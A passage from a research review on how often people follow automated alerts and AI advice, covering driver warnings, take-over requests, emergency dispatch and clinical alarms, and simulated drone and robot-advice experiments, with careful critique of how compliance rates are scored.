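Drivers braked after about 40% of all alerts, if the scored alerts had the same mix of situations as the full set. The low rate in the last row doesn't mean that drivers ignored danger, because the researchers sorted alerts by what happened over the next 4 seconds. If the car ahead turned off the road in that time, the driver no longer had a reason to brake. Some drivers also responded by changing lanes or lifting off the accelerator, which the rule did not count.

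Owners could choose how early the alert came. The odds that they did not brake were 57% higher with the latest setting than with the earliest. Late alerts may be less persuasive, but part of the difference may come from the study's exclusion of drivers who had already begun to brake. With a late alert, this exclusion removes more of the drivers who saw a reason to brake. The study did not report how many drivers it excluded.

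When an owner switched the alerts off, the car kept logging them silently. These silent alerts could have provided a background match rate, but Flannagan and colleagues scored failures to brake only when the alerts were on. They did find that when the car ahead was slowing or stopped, drivers took 0.75 seconds to brake with the alerts on the earliest setting and 0.83 seconds with them off. Drivers braked equally hard in both cases, at about 2.5 metres per second squared.

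The gain was much larger, at 0.45 seconds, in the Michigan trial described earlier, in which the same people drove with and without warnings. One likely reason is that Flannagan and colleagues discarded any braking in the first 0.4 seconds, which removes the fastest responses. The General Motors owners also chose whether to switch the alerts off. Those who did followed other cars slightly more closely, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

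A driver can respond to a warning and still crash. In trials by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, drivers looked away from the road before a warning of a collision ahead. Alerts that tightened the seat belt worked best, but drivers crashed in 17 of the 32 trials that used them.

### Lane warnings and drivers who switch them off

The typical car in the General Motors trial gave 37 lane warnings per 100 miles when the system was on, compared with about one collision alert on the earliest setting. In nearly new cars, about 20% of lane warnings came with an unsignalled lane change, and this share grew with mileage.

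Counting every car that stayed in its lane as following the warning would give a rate of about 80%. That figure would mean very little, because drivers who drift over a line nearly always steer back anyway. It would also include warnings the car recorded while the system was off.

Many owners drove with the warnings off. They had lane warnings off for half of their driving time, but collision alerts off for only 9%. The form of the warning seems to matter. Drivers whose cars beeped had lane warnings off 68% of the time, compared with 36% for those whose seats vibrated. However, most of the beeping cars were a different model, with different owners.

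The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has more recent figures. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports a check of the settings in 2,384 cars at dealers' service centres near Washington, DC, in 2023. Lane systems were on in 87% of the cars, up from 51% in a similar check in 2016. Many newer systems steer the car back as well as warning the driver, and drivers left these on more often. But the share of lane systems switched on ranged from 56% to 99% by manufacturer, and the two checks covered different sets of manufacturers, so part of the rise may come from the mix of cars.

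Automatic steering and braking make newer logs harder to interpret. A car that returns to its lane after a warning may have steered itself, and almost every new car sold in the United States can brake automatically. The car's path and speed therefore no longer show whether the driver followed a warning, so the analyst needs to know what the driver did with the wheel and pedals.

### Requests to take back control

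Some cars drive themselves in certain conditions but signal the driver to take over in situations they can't handle. In the simulator study by Karimi and colleagues, every driver eventually took over. Researchers usually report how long drivers take to respond, not what share respond in time.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 studies. Its average take-over time across 520 cases was 2.72 seconds, according to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. The review's own average for 1,143 take-overs in real cars from four manufacturers is only 1.14 seconds. If the manufacturers were testing their own systems, the drivers were probably watching the road and expecting trouble. Wang and Zhou note that on-road studies of take-over requests remain small and scripted, so neither average reliably shows how quickly ordinary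 owners take over.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of take-over times. To estimate how many drivers would respond too late, we need the spread as well as the average. In one group listed in the review, older drivers who had been reading before the request took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, about 8% of them would need more than 7 seconds, a common allowance in experiments. That request was not urgent, so fewer might be late in an emergency. But a driver who first turns the wheel after 6.9 seconds has responded within the allowance and still has almost no time left to avoid a collision.

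Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. The review reports that when Wu and colleagues allowed 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds, average take-over times were 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds. A response-time cutoff from a study that gave drivers little time could therefore count drivers who had more time as failing to respond.

The meta-analyses disagree about urgency. The 2019 analysis compared studies in three ways, and each linked greater urgency to faster take-overs. Sekadakis and Yannis covered 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* and found that take-over times were 37% longer when requests were urgent. Comparisons between studies can easily mislead, because experiments that use urgent requests may differ in other ways. The earlier result seems more likely to be right, partly because Sekadakis and Yannis also found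 that take-over times rose by 1.8% for each extra second drivers had, which suggests that people respond faster under pressure.

In the same analysis, however, shorter take-over times went with harder acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste may have caused these problems, or they may have come from the dangerous situations that required a fast response.

### Half a second to decide

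Most take-over studies measure when the driver acts. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether drivers follow an automated car's suggestions. Each scripted suggestion was about whether to avoid a possible collision at a junction, whether to overtake, or whether to take the longer or shorter route.

The researchers first asked 315 people online to rate the outcome of each decision from −10 to 10, assuming the car's suggestion was correct. The table shows the average ratings for the collision task.

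| Driver's decision | Car correctly suggests avoiding | Car correctly suggests not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Do not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

Their model weights these ratings by how often the car is right:

expected gain = p · G(d, v) + (1 − p) · G(d, v′)

Here p is the car's accuracy, d is the driver's decision, v is the car's suggestion, v′ is the opposite suggestion, and G is the average rating. A driver who always picks the decision with the higher expected gain achieves what Zhang and colleagues call the optimal perceived gain.

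Suppose the car suggests not avoiding and is right 60% of the time. Avoiding anyway has an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 5.57 = 2.38, while following the suggestion has an expected gain of only 0.08. At 90% accuracy, following is better, with an expected gain of 2.10 compared with 0.78 for avoiding. The two gains are equal at about 79% accuracy. A suggestion to avoid is worth following at both 60% and 90% accuracy. When the car is 60% accurate, a driver therefore does best by always avoiding, which means following half of the suggestions if the two kinds are equally common. When it is 90% accurate, the driver does best by following every suggestion.

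In the first simulator experiment, 54 people sat at a monitor and were told that the car was 60%, 90% or 99% accurate. They then heard its suggestions and chose by pressing a key. They had no time limit and took 3.5 seconds on average. They followed more suggestions when the stated accuracy was higher, but the share they followed stayed below that accuracy. At 90%, they followed fewer than nine in ten suggestions, although following all of them was the best choice in every task according to the published ratings. On average, their gain was 15.4% below the optimum.

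Another 54 people then made the same kinds of choices with 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to decide. The researchers told them that the car was 90% accurate, but the design included an incorrect outcome for every correct one. Participants saw no results during the trials, so they couldn't learn that the car was less reliable than that.

| Time to decide | Average shortfall from the optimal gain |
|---|---|
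| 0.5 s | 48.8% |
| 1.5 s | 38.4% |
| 2.5 s | 24.4% |

When people had less time, they followed more of the car's suggestions in the collision task. In the other two tasks, they chose the cautious option more often when they had less time, whatever the car suggested. One participant explained, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear." The paper uses only charts to show how often people followed suggestions.

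Zhang and colleagues treat both habits as departures from rational choice, but their model does not clearly support this. When the stated accuracy is 90%, the best strategy is to follow every suggestion, so people who followed more suggestions in the collision task should have come closer to the optimum. Instead, the reported shortfall from that optimum grew as time ran short and varied little between tasks. The direction of the change in how often people followed suggestions is therefore easier to interpret than the measure of decision quality.

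The half-second limit was also easier to meet than it sounds, because it began when the voice stopped, so people could start deciding while they listened. They had practised until they met the limit five times in a row, and they only had to press a key, whereas a real driver would have to steer or brake.

In a follow-up, eight people sometimes heard beeps before a suggestion. Their gain was 79% of the optimum when the beeps came only in situations where earlier participants had decided badly, compared with 41% when the beeps came every time and 29% with no beeps. With so few people and only twelve trials in each condition, these estimates are not reliable, but they justify a larger test.

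### Recommended speeds and speed limits

Advice about speed gives drivers longer to respond, but many choose to keep the sound off. Cox and colleagues found visual speed-limit warnings on in 70% of the cars that had them. In cars that also offered an audible warning, it was on in only 14%. In an earlier survey they cite, over 60% of drivers said they would be open to keeping such a sound on.

A following rate for these warnings would cover only drivers who had left them on. If every driver who heard the sound slowed down at once, the rate would be 100%, but the sound would affect only 14% of the cars. Many systems also let the driver choose how far above the limit the warning comes, so two drivers at the same speed on the same road may receive different numbers of warnings.

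Another kind of advice is a speed that should get the car to the next traffic light while it is green. Kent and Choudhry, in *Going Green by Seeing the Greens*, describe a 2019 trial in Ottawa in which seven city employees drove their normal rounds with a phone app that calculated this speed from predicted signal timings. The app covered all 1,178 traffic lights in the city's network. It showed its advice in alternate weeks for the first five weeks, then throughout the last three.

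Kent and Choudhry report fuel use, not how often drivers followed the advice. The vehicles used about 2.5% less fuel per kilometre in weeks with advice. Between the first week, without advice, and the sixth, with it, the saving was 7.8% on roads where advice was available. This figure is less reliable because it compares only two weeks and the drivers' tasks varied from week to week. Savings also varied widely between drivers. The oldest driver rarely used the advice and saved nothing, while the keenest saved 14.4%.

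Fuel use is a poor substitute for measuring how often drivers follow advice, but it avoids the difficulty of scoring whether a driver followed a recommended speed. This is harder to score than braking, which has a clear start, because the driver must reach the speed and then hold it. Suppose the app recommends 45 km/h to a driver travelling at 50, and the log records speeds of 50, 50, 49, 47, 46, 45, 44, 46, 47 and 48 over the next ten seconds.

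| Tolerance | Seconds within tolerance |
|---|---|
| 1 km/h either way | 4 of 10 |
| 2 km/h either way | 6 of 10 |
| 5 km/h either way | 10 of 10 |

With the widest tolerance, the driver would also have scored 10 of 10 by ignoring the app and staying at 50. The narrowest tolerance lowers the score for changes in speed that most drivers would not notice. The analyst must also decide how long the driver must hold the speed, and whether to exclude the first few seconds, when even a willing driver is still slowing down. If the recommended speed changes on the way to the light, the analyst must make these choices again for each new speed.

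In the Ottawa trial, the app sometimes showed a minimum speed rather than a target speed. On the approach to a green light, it showed the lowest speed that would get the driver there before the light turned red. A driver who went faster would not match the displayed speed but would still reach the light in time. A scoring rule should therefore treat the displayed speed as a lower limit, but then almost anyone driving normally would count as following the advice whenever the minimum was low.

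Other traffic can also prevent a willing driver from following the advice. The keenest driver in Ottawa saved up to 18% outside the busy periods but only 9.8% in the morning rush. If the log didn't record the car ahead, the same driver would look less cooperative during the rush than at quieter times. When the advice is to slow down for congestion, drivers who ignore it can look cooperative, because the queue soon forces them to slow down too.

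Some trials collect data that could help separate the effect of the advice from the effect of traffic. *Polestar 2 with Time-to-red/Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory (GLOSA)*, from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, describes a test in which 15 drivers each made two trips on the same route, one with the app's advice and one without. The trip without advice can show how the same driver behaves on the same road, though not in the same traffic. *Assessing Connected Vehicle's Response to Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory* uses a field test to measure how often and how quickly drivers respond, then uses those values in a traffic simulation. An analyst could combine the two approaches by counting how often drivers change speed towards the recommendation on each trip, at the points where the app gives advice or would have given it.

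## How often do clinicians and emergency dispatchers act on urgent alerts?

Clinicians and emergency dispatchers get many alerts that need no action, and they usually have other evidence about the patient. In the clearest test of how much an urgent alert influences them, researchers randomly chose which alerts dispatchers at Copenhagen's emergency call centre would see.

### Cardiac arrest on the telephone

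When someone phones to report a collapse, the dispatcher must work out whether the person's heart has stopped, send help and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested machine-learning software that analysed calls live and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. Once the probability passed a set threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

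Over 16 months the software processed 169,049 calls. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls that it flagged as possible cardiac arrests, showing the alert in about half and only logging it in the rest. They kept only the calls in which a national register confirmed an arrest, then excluded some others, including those where CPR had begun before the caller phoned, which left 654. Evaluators who did not know which alerts had appeared reviewed the recordings and noted when the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

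| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 103 s | 102 s |
| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 s | 22 s |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

A raw following rate of 93% would greatly overstate the alerts' influence, because dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of arrests. The corrected rate is (0.931 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 27%, with a 95% interval from roughly −22% to 57%. The alerts may therefore have had no influence, or may have caught half of the arrests that dispatchers would otherwise have missed. The timing is more informative. Measured from the time of the alert, dispatchers who saw it recognised the arrest only 2 seconds sooner than those who did not, so few of them can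 have acted on the alert alone.

The scoring rule had no response window, so it counted a dispatcher's recognition of the arrest at any point in the call, even before the alert appeared.

Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of 1,110 cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But the trial could include only calls that the software had flagged, and in the comparison group dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those arrests without alerts. Most of the arrests that dispatchers missed were in calls that the software also missed or that the trial left out. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5.

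Dispatchers also had good reason to wait for more evidence, since 82% of the alerts they saw were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software did not show why it raised an alert, so a dispatcher could not check whether it had detected something important or misinterpreted the caller's words.

Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, including the suppressed ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Dispatchers saw a correct alert and still missed the arrest in only 22 of the 54 cases. The other 32 were in the group that saw no alerts.

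In the same data, the measured rate of following alerts depends heavily on which action is counted as matching the alert. Dispatchers sent the full response in about 65% of the calls with false alerts, counting shown and suppressed alerts together. An analyst who scored vehicles sent instead of arrests recognised would therefore find that dispatchers "followed" most of the false alerts, including some they never saw.

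The trial may also understate the benefit of the alerts. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so what they learned from one alert could have helped them recognise an arrest in a later call without one. The researchers acknowledge this and also think they should have trained the dispatchers more.

### Low blood pressure during surgery

Anaesthesiologists usually have a few minutes to respond to a prediction of low blood pressure. The Hypotension Prediction Index, machine-learning software from Edwards Lifesciences, analyses the pressure wave in an artery and gives a score of up to 100. A high score means the patient's average arterial pressure will probably soon fall below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), a level associated with damage to the heart and kidneys.

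*The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery* (Wijnberge, Schenk and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for HYPE, a trial in Amsterdam with 60 randomised patients. In one group, a sound and a flickering light went off when the index reached 85, and the researchers asked the anaesthesiologist to act on the alarm, preferably within 2 minutes. A second screen showed measurements that could help explain the coming fall in blood pressure, and a flowchart linked possible causes to treatments such as fluids or drugs that tighten the blood vessels. In the other group, the monitor ran under a cover. A researcher took notes in the operating theatre throughout every operation, and the planned outcomes included the time to treatment and the number of departures from the protocol.

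The covered monitor makes it possible to measure a background match rate. This rate could be high because the ordinary monitor also shows the pressure falling. However, the plan counts an alarm only if the index stays at 85 or above for at least a minute. If the anaesthesiologist treats the patient at once and the index drops below 85 within that minute, the plan leaves out one of the fastest responses. The plan also gives no rule for an alarm that goes off while an earlier treatment is still taking effect.

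In the results, patients had low pressure for a median of 8.0 minutes with the alarm and 32.7 minutes without it, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*. The trial's main measure also takes account of how low the pressure fell:

time-weighted average = (mmHg below 65 × minutes below 65) / minutes of surgery

A patient whose pressure is 10 mmHg too low for 6 minutes of a 150-minute operation scores 60/150, or 0.4 mmHg. *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction*, another review, gives the HYPE figures as 0.10 mmHg with the alarm and 0.44 mmHg without it.

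A drop this large suggests that anaesthesiologists acted on many of the alarms, but it doesn't tell us what fraction they followed. An anaesthesiologist may prevent several later alarms with one well-chosen infusion, or give three hurried injections in response to three separate alarms. The alarm also came with a flowchart, an extra screen and a researcher in the room, any of which could have encouraged earlier treatment.

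In a similar trial with 60 patients, *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* (2024), the time-weighted average was 0.02 mmHg with the index and 0.37 without. Anaesthesiologists in the index group started treatment when the score passed 85, but those in the comparison group started only once the pressure was below 65, so their patients had to have some low pressure before treatment was due. The result supports treating early, but an ordinary pressure alarm set well above 65 might have done as well. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (Mulder, Florax and colleagues, 2026) is the plan for a trial that will test this.

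Few trials report how often clinicians followed the treatment protocol. In one trial without a comparison group, 122 patients had surgery with a version of the monitor that also indicated the likely cause of the coming fall. Clinicians complied with the protocol 77.1% of the time (95% interval 74.5% to 79.6%). An interval that narrow implies a sample of about a thousand decisions rather than 122 patients, and it will understate the uncertainty if some anaesthesiologists complied much more often than others.

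HYPE compared usual care with the index and its flowchart combined, so it could not show which of the two helped. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* (2025), a small German trial, randomised patients having major surgery on the face and jaw to usual care, a treatment protocol alone, or a protocol guided by the index. The index-guided protocol reduced the duration, frequency and severity of low blood pressure, but only 25 patients were planned for each group, which is few for separating the index's effect from the protocol's.

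Until 2025, most of the evidence came from small trials that measured blood pressure, and their results looked favourable. In *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025) tested whether using the index improved outcomes for 917 patients having abdominal surgery at 28 hospitals. Patients received either usual care or care under a protocol that called for treatment whenever the index passed 80. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the index group and 7.0% of the usual-care group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall, complications were no less common in the index group.

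Unlike HYPE, this trial had no researcher in the operating theatre to watch how anaesthesiologists used the index, and it collected no data on adherence or on blood pressure during surgery. The hospitals had to show beforehand that their staff could use the system properly, but nobody knows how many alerts the staff treated during the trial. They may have ignored many, or treated nearly all of them without protecting the kidneys. Usual care could include other advanced monitors, so it may also have been good enough to leave little to gain.

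A smaller trial makes poor adherence a less convincing explanation. Habicher and colleagues, whose results appear in *Year in Review 2025*, randomised 150 patients having lung surgery, with treatment due when the index reached 70. Patients in the index group had fewer and shorter periods of low blood pressure, so the anaesthesiologists must have changed their treatment. Yet kidney injury was no less common with the index, occurring in 5 of 75 patients compared with 3 of 71 without it, though there were too few cases to rule out a benefit.

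The results of the supervised HYPE trial and the 28-hospital trial do not conflict, because the first measured blood pressure and the second kidney injury. They therefore do not show that closer supervision makes a trial succeed, and no trial assigned anaesthesiologists at random to higher or lower adherence. The effect on blood pressure is also less certain than it first appeared. In *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*, Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2025) pooled the randomised trials in abdominal surgery and found less low blood pressure when clinicians used the index. They consider the clinical importance of this uncertain because the trials were unblinded and had a high risk of bias.

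### Alarms at the bedside

Unlike an anaesthesiologist, who stays with one patient, a ward nurse may be in another room when an alarm sounds. Researchers filmed for 210 hours in the rooms of 40 patients at a children's hospital, using up to six cameras per room (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*). The monitors sounded an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate or oxygen level crossed a set limit. Research assistants and physicians reviewed the video and classed an alarm as needing action if staff treated the patient or consulted a colleague at the bedside, or should have done so.

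The researchers counted a response as starting when the nurse entered the room or looked in through a door or window. They timed only potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, so they did not count care already under way as a response.

| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms about the patient's condition | 1,014 | 1,431 |
| Share that needed action | 12.9% | 1.0% |
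| Alarms timed | 307 | 878 |
| A quarter of responses came within | 0.8 min | 3.2 min |
| Half came within | 3.3 min | 9.8 min |
| Three quarters came within | 14.4 min | 22.4 min |

If only visits within about 3 minutes counted as responses, nurses would have responded to nearly half of the alarms in intensive care and a quarter of those on the ward. With a 15-minute limit, the intensive-care rate would be above 75%. These rates don't measure how often the alarm caused the visit. If a ward nurse visited for other reasons at random times, once every 20 minutes on average, 39% of alarms would get a "response" within 9.8 minutes even if nobody heard them. One visit also counts as a response to every alarm since the previous visit.

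The times are probably a little too short as well. When an alarm sounded near the end of a recording while the nurse was away, the researchers could not tell when the nurse came back. They dropped these 108 alarms instead of treating them as censored. Four of the 36 nurses also said they had responded faster because they knew the cameras were on.

Slow responses did not necessarily put patients at risk, since so few alarms needed action. In intensive care, oxygen alarms needed action far more often than heart-rate alarms (38.6% versus 1.0%). But most alarms sent the nurse's phone a text message with only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse in another room who had only the message could not tell which kind it was.

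The lead author, Christopher Bonafide, was more positive about nurses' judgement after a later study of 100 patients, in which about 0.5% of more than 11,000 alarms needed action. He told HealthDay that they were doing "a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important". The median response time was 6 minutes when no family members were present and 12 minutes when they were. Because so few alarms were important, those medians almost entirely reflect responses to alarms that can wait.

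In another hospital's intensive-care unit for newborns, many nurses reported the opposite, that they responded faster when parents were in the room. The study, *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, also used cameras, which took a picture every 5 seconds. A nurse was already in the room for 35% of critical alarms, and the researchers think nursing care itself set off many of them. A log that scored a nurse's presence as a response would count all of these alarms as answered immediately.

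*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* counted an intensive-care nurse's response as effective only if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% before training to 46.9% afterwards. The remaining 53% includes late responses as well as alarms that nurses ignored or silenced, so not all of those alarms went unanswered.

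### Three hours to act on sepsis

An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can count as followed even if clinicians act on it hours after it appears. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) uses machine learning on electronic health records to find patients at risk of sepsis. In a study of more than 590,000 patient visits and admissions, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within 3 hours than when the alert went unaddressed, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025).

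A clinician who acted after 5 minutes and one who acted after 2 hours and 55 minutes both met that limit. In the second case, a new test result, a colleague's request or a routine visit may have prompted the action. The difference in deaths doesn't show whether the alert prompted it, because clinicians chose which alerts to act on and may have responded fastest when the signs of sepsis were clear and the patient was easier to treat.

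*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Thailand in which the measured effect of machine-learning alerts depended on the time limit. Hospital staff gave antibiotics within an hour to 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group and about 60% of those with standard care, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. With a 3-hour limit, the difference was about 5.5 points.

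Whether the alerts matter less at 3 hours than at 1 hour depends on how many patients would have had antibiotics by 3 hours anyway. At 1 hour the corrected rate is about 21%. If 74.5% of the standard-care group and 80% of the alert group had antibiotics by 3 hours, the corrected rate would be almost the same, at 22%. If the figures were 84.5% and 90%, it would be 35%. Both time limits run from the patient's arrival in the emergency department, not from the alert, so the totals include antibiotics that staff gave before any alert appeared.

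Hospitals sometimes measure acknowledgement instead of treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, reports that staff at one large American health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. This may be partly because the alerts came too late to be useful. The commentary also reports that the model's success in picking out high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Many alerts may have told clinicians about patients they were already investigating, so a doctor who dismissed one may already have been doing what it recommended.

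## How often do people follow AI in simulated control tasks?

In the laboratory, unlike in hospitals and cockpits, experimenters can set how often the advice is wrong, then compare how people respond to right and wrong advice in otherwise similar cases. Most of the assistants in the following experiments are scripts that give wrong advice at a set rate, though the researchers presented them to participants as AI or as robots. Only one of the main experiments gave people just a few seconds to respond.

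### Two and a half seconds to identify a target

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, a virtual-reality study, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) showed 17 people the view from a drone flying over a dark landscape. As each object came into view, participants pressed one joystick button for a target or another for a non-target. A marker appeared over the object for 2.5 seconds, red if an AI assistant judged the object a target and blue if not. Participants knew that the assistant made mistakes. If they answered after the marker disappeared, the trial counted as a miss.

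One assistant coloured the marker at once and was right 78% of the time. The other took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

| | Instant assistant | Delayed assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Advice wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

These figures measure accuracy, but they also limit how often people could have followed the advice. With only two possible answers, a correct answer to right advice always matches the advice. When the advice is wrong, an incorrect trial means the participant either gave the advised answer or didn't respond. Participants therefore followed 87.1% of the right advice from the instant assistant and 90.3% from the delayed one, and at most 49.8% and 38.9% of the wrong advice. For all advice together, the rate is at most 79% for the instant assistant and at least 81% for the delayed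 one. The delayed assistant's rate is higher because it made fewer mistakes, even though people resisted a larger share of them.

Participants were right half the time when the instant assistant made a mistake. Baker and colleagues call this response "blind compliance", but people who complied blindly would have been wrong almost every time.

The study had no condition without an assistant, so it didn't measure a background match rate. Influence can still be estimated from the difference in people's accuracy between trials with right and wrong advice. Suppose people take the advice in a fraction f of trials and judge for themselves in the rest, where they are right with probability a. Their accuracy is then f + (1 − f)a when the advice is right and (1 − f)a when it is wrong. The difference is f, which is 37% for the instant assistant and 29% for the delayed one. These corrected following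 rates are less than half the raw ones.

The estimates are rough. They imply that people working alone would have been right 80% of the time in one condition and 86% in the other, although the scenery was equally dark in both. Late answers also distort the estimates. If people hesitate when the advice contradicts what they see, some will miss the deadline, and the formula counts those misses as influence. This distortion matters most for the delayed assistant, which left people only 0.9 to 1.6 seconds to answer.

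It is also unclear why people resisted more of the delayed assistant's mistakes. Baker and colleagues argue that the delay let people form their own view first. Some participants may have answered before the advice appeared and so couldn't have followed it, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened. The assistants also differed in reliability, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of delay. People would normally follow a more reliable assistant more, so reliability probably doesn't explain the result, but a proper test would need two equally reliable assistants. The sample was also small, with each person seeing only about 15 mistakes from the delayed assistant.

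### A robot that advises on protective gear

Several experiments use a simulated search of buildings that may contain gunmen or dangerous chemicals. A robot enters each building first and advises the participant whether to wear protective gear. The gear always works but takes time to put on. Entering a dangerous building without it means a virtual death and a long delay. These penalties create the pressure to decide quickly, and the papers report no deadline for each choice.

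In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) used three such experiments to test whether a person's first choice predicts later ones.

| Participants | Buildings | Later following rate of people who followed the first suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 198 people online | 24 | 9 points higher |
| 53 cadets at West Point, the US military academy | 120 | 4 points higher |
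| 148 people online | 45 | 12 points higher |

The first choice predicted later behaviour only weakly in all three, accounting for 3% to 12% of the variation between people. A designer therefore could not safely adapt an assistant to someone based on one decision.

A choice made just after a mistake predicted later choices better. In the 45-building experiment, the robot made its first mistake at the sixth building. People who followed its advice at the seventh followed 19 percentage points more of the remaining suggestions than people who did not. But a longer record did not always help. The cadets' choices in their first 15 buildings showed no relation to their later ones.

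A questionnaire about people's general willingness to trust others was a worse predictor of how often they followed the advice. Scores had no predictive value in two of the experiments, and in the third, people who scored one point higher followed about 5 percentage points less of the advice. This is further reason to record what people do instead of asking how trusting they are. But early choices may reflect habits that have little to do with the robot. For example, a cautious person who always wears the gear will match every suggestion to wear it, early and late.

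Overall following rates are harder to find. In the 24-building experiment, some robots were always right and others were right 80% of the time. The following rate after the first building was about 76% in the group used as the statistical baseline, but it varied widely between groups.

A second paper, *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), provides enough data to bound the following rate in the 45-building experiment. Participants made 29.4 correct choices on average. The robot made five mistakes, so anyone who followed all its advice would have made 40 correct choices. If participants rejected none of the five wrong suggestions, they followed an average of 34.4 suggestions, and if they rejected all five, they followed 24.4. The following rate was therefore between 54% and 77%. Most of the participants' errors came from ignoring good advice.

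In the same experiment, people followed more suggestions when the robot explained both its decision and what it had learned from the outcome. The increase seemed to come from suggestions to go without the gear, which are riskier to follow.

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), participants searched buildings with the help of a robot that was right only 70% of the time. They weren't told how reliable it was. Half the buildings contained gunmen. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 seconds in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. The researchers fitted a model to data from 196 people, treating each person as being in either a trusting or a distrusting state. The model implies that people followed about 85% of first suggestions.

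That is too many if the aim is to save time. When this robot recommends light armour, there is a 30% chance of gunmen, so light armour takes 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. Unless participants have other evidence about the building, they do best by always wearing heavy armour, which matches half of the robot's suggestions even if they ignore its advice. Advice to wear light armour is worth following only if the robot is right more than 80% of the time.

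Akash and colleagues found that people were more likely to enter or stay in the trusting state when the robot recommended heavy armour. They describe this both as over-trust in low-risk situations and as caution. Caution alone could explain the result, because the model estimates trust from agreement, and a person who prefers heavy armour will agree whenever the robot recommends it.

The model also has a slower state, interpreted as high workload, in which responses take about 3 seconds on average. With the 2.5-second deadline used in the virtual-reality drone study, about 46% of responses in that state would be too late, though people might have answered faster if they had faced that deadline.

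### Following a robot out of a building

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in what appeared to be a real fire. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 followed it, although half had just seen it guide people badly.

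In Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled a robot that guided people badly, leading them into the wrong room and going round in a circle twice. Only 13 people were in the group that saw this, so the underlying following rate could be as low as about 75%.

The team also tested more obvious failures. For some participants, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said it had broken down. During the emergency, it directed others to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World, a trade magazine, that 37 of the 42 participants in total followed the robot, 3 left by the marked exit and 2 waited with the robot. If the 42 include the 26 from the main test, 11 of the other 16 followed it.

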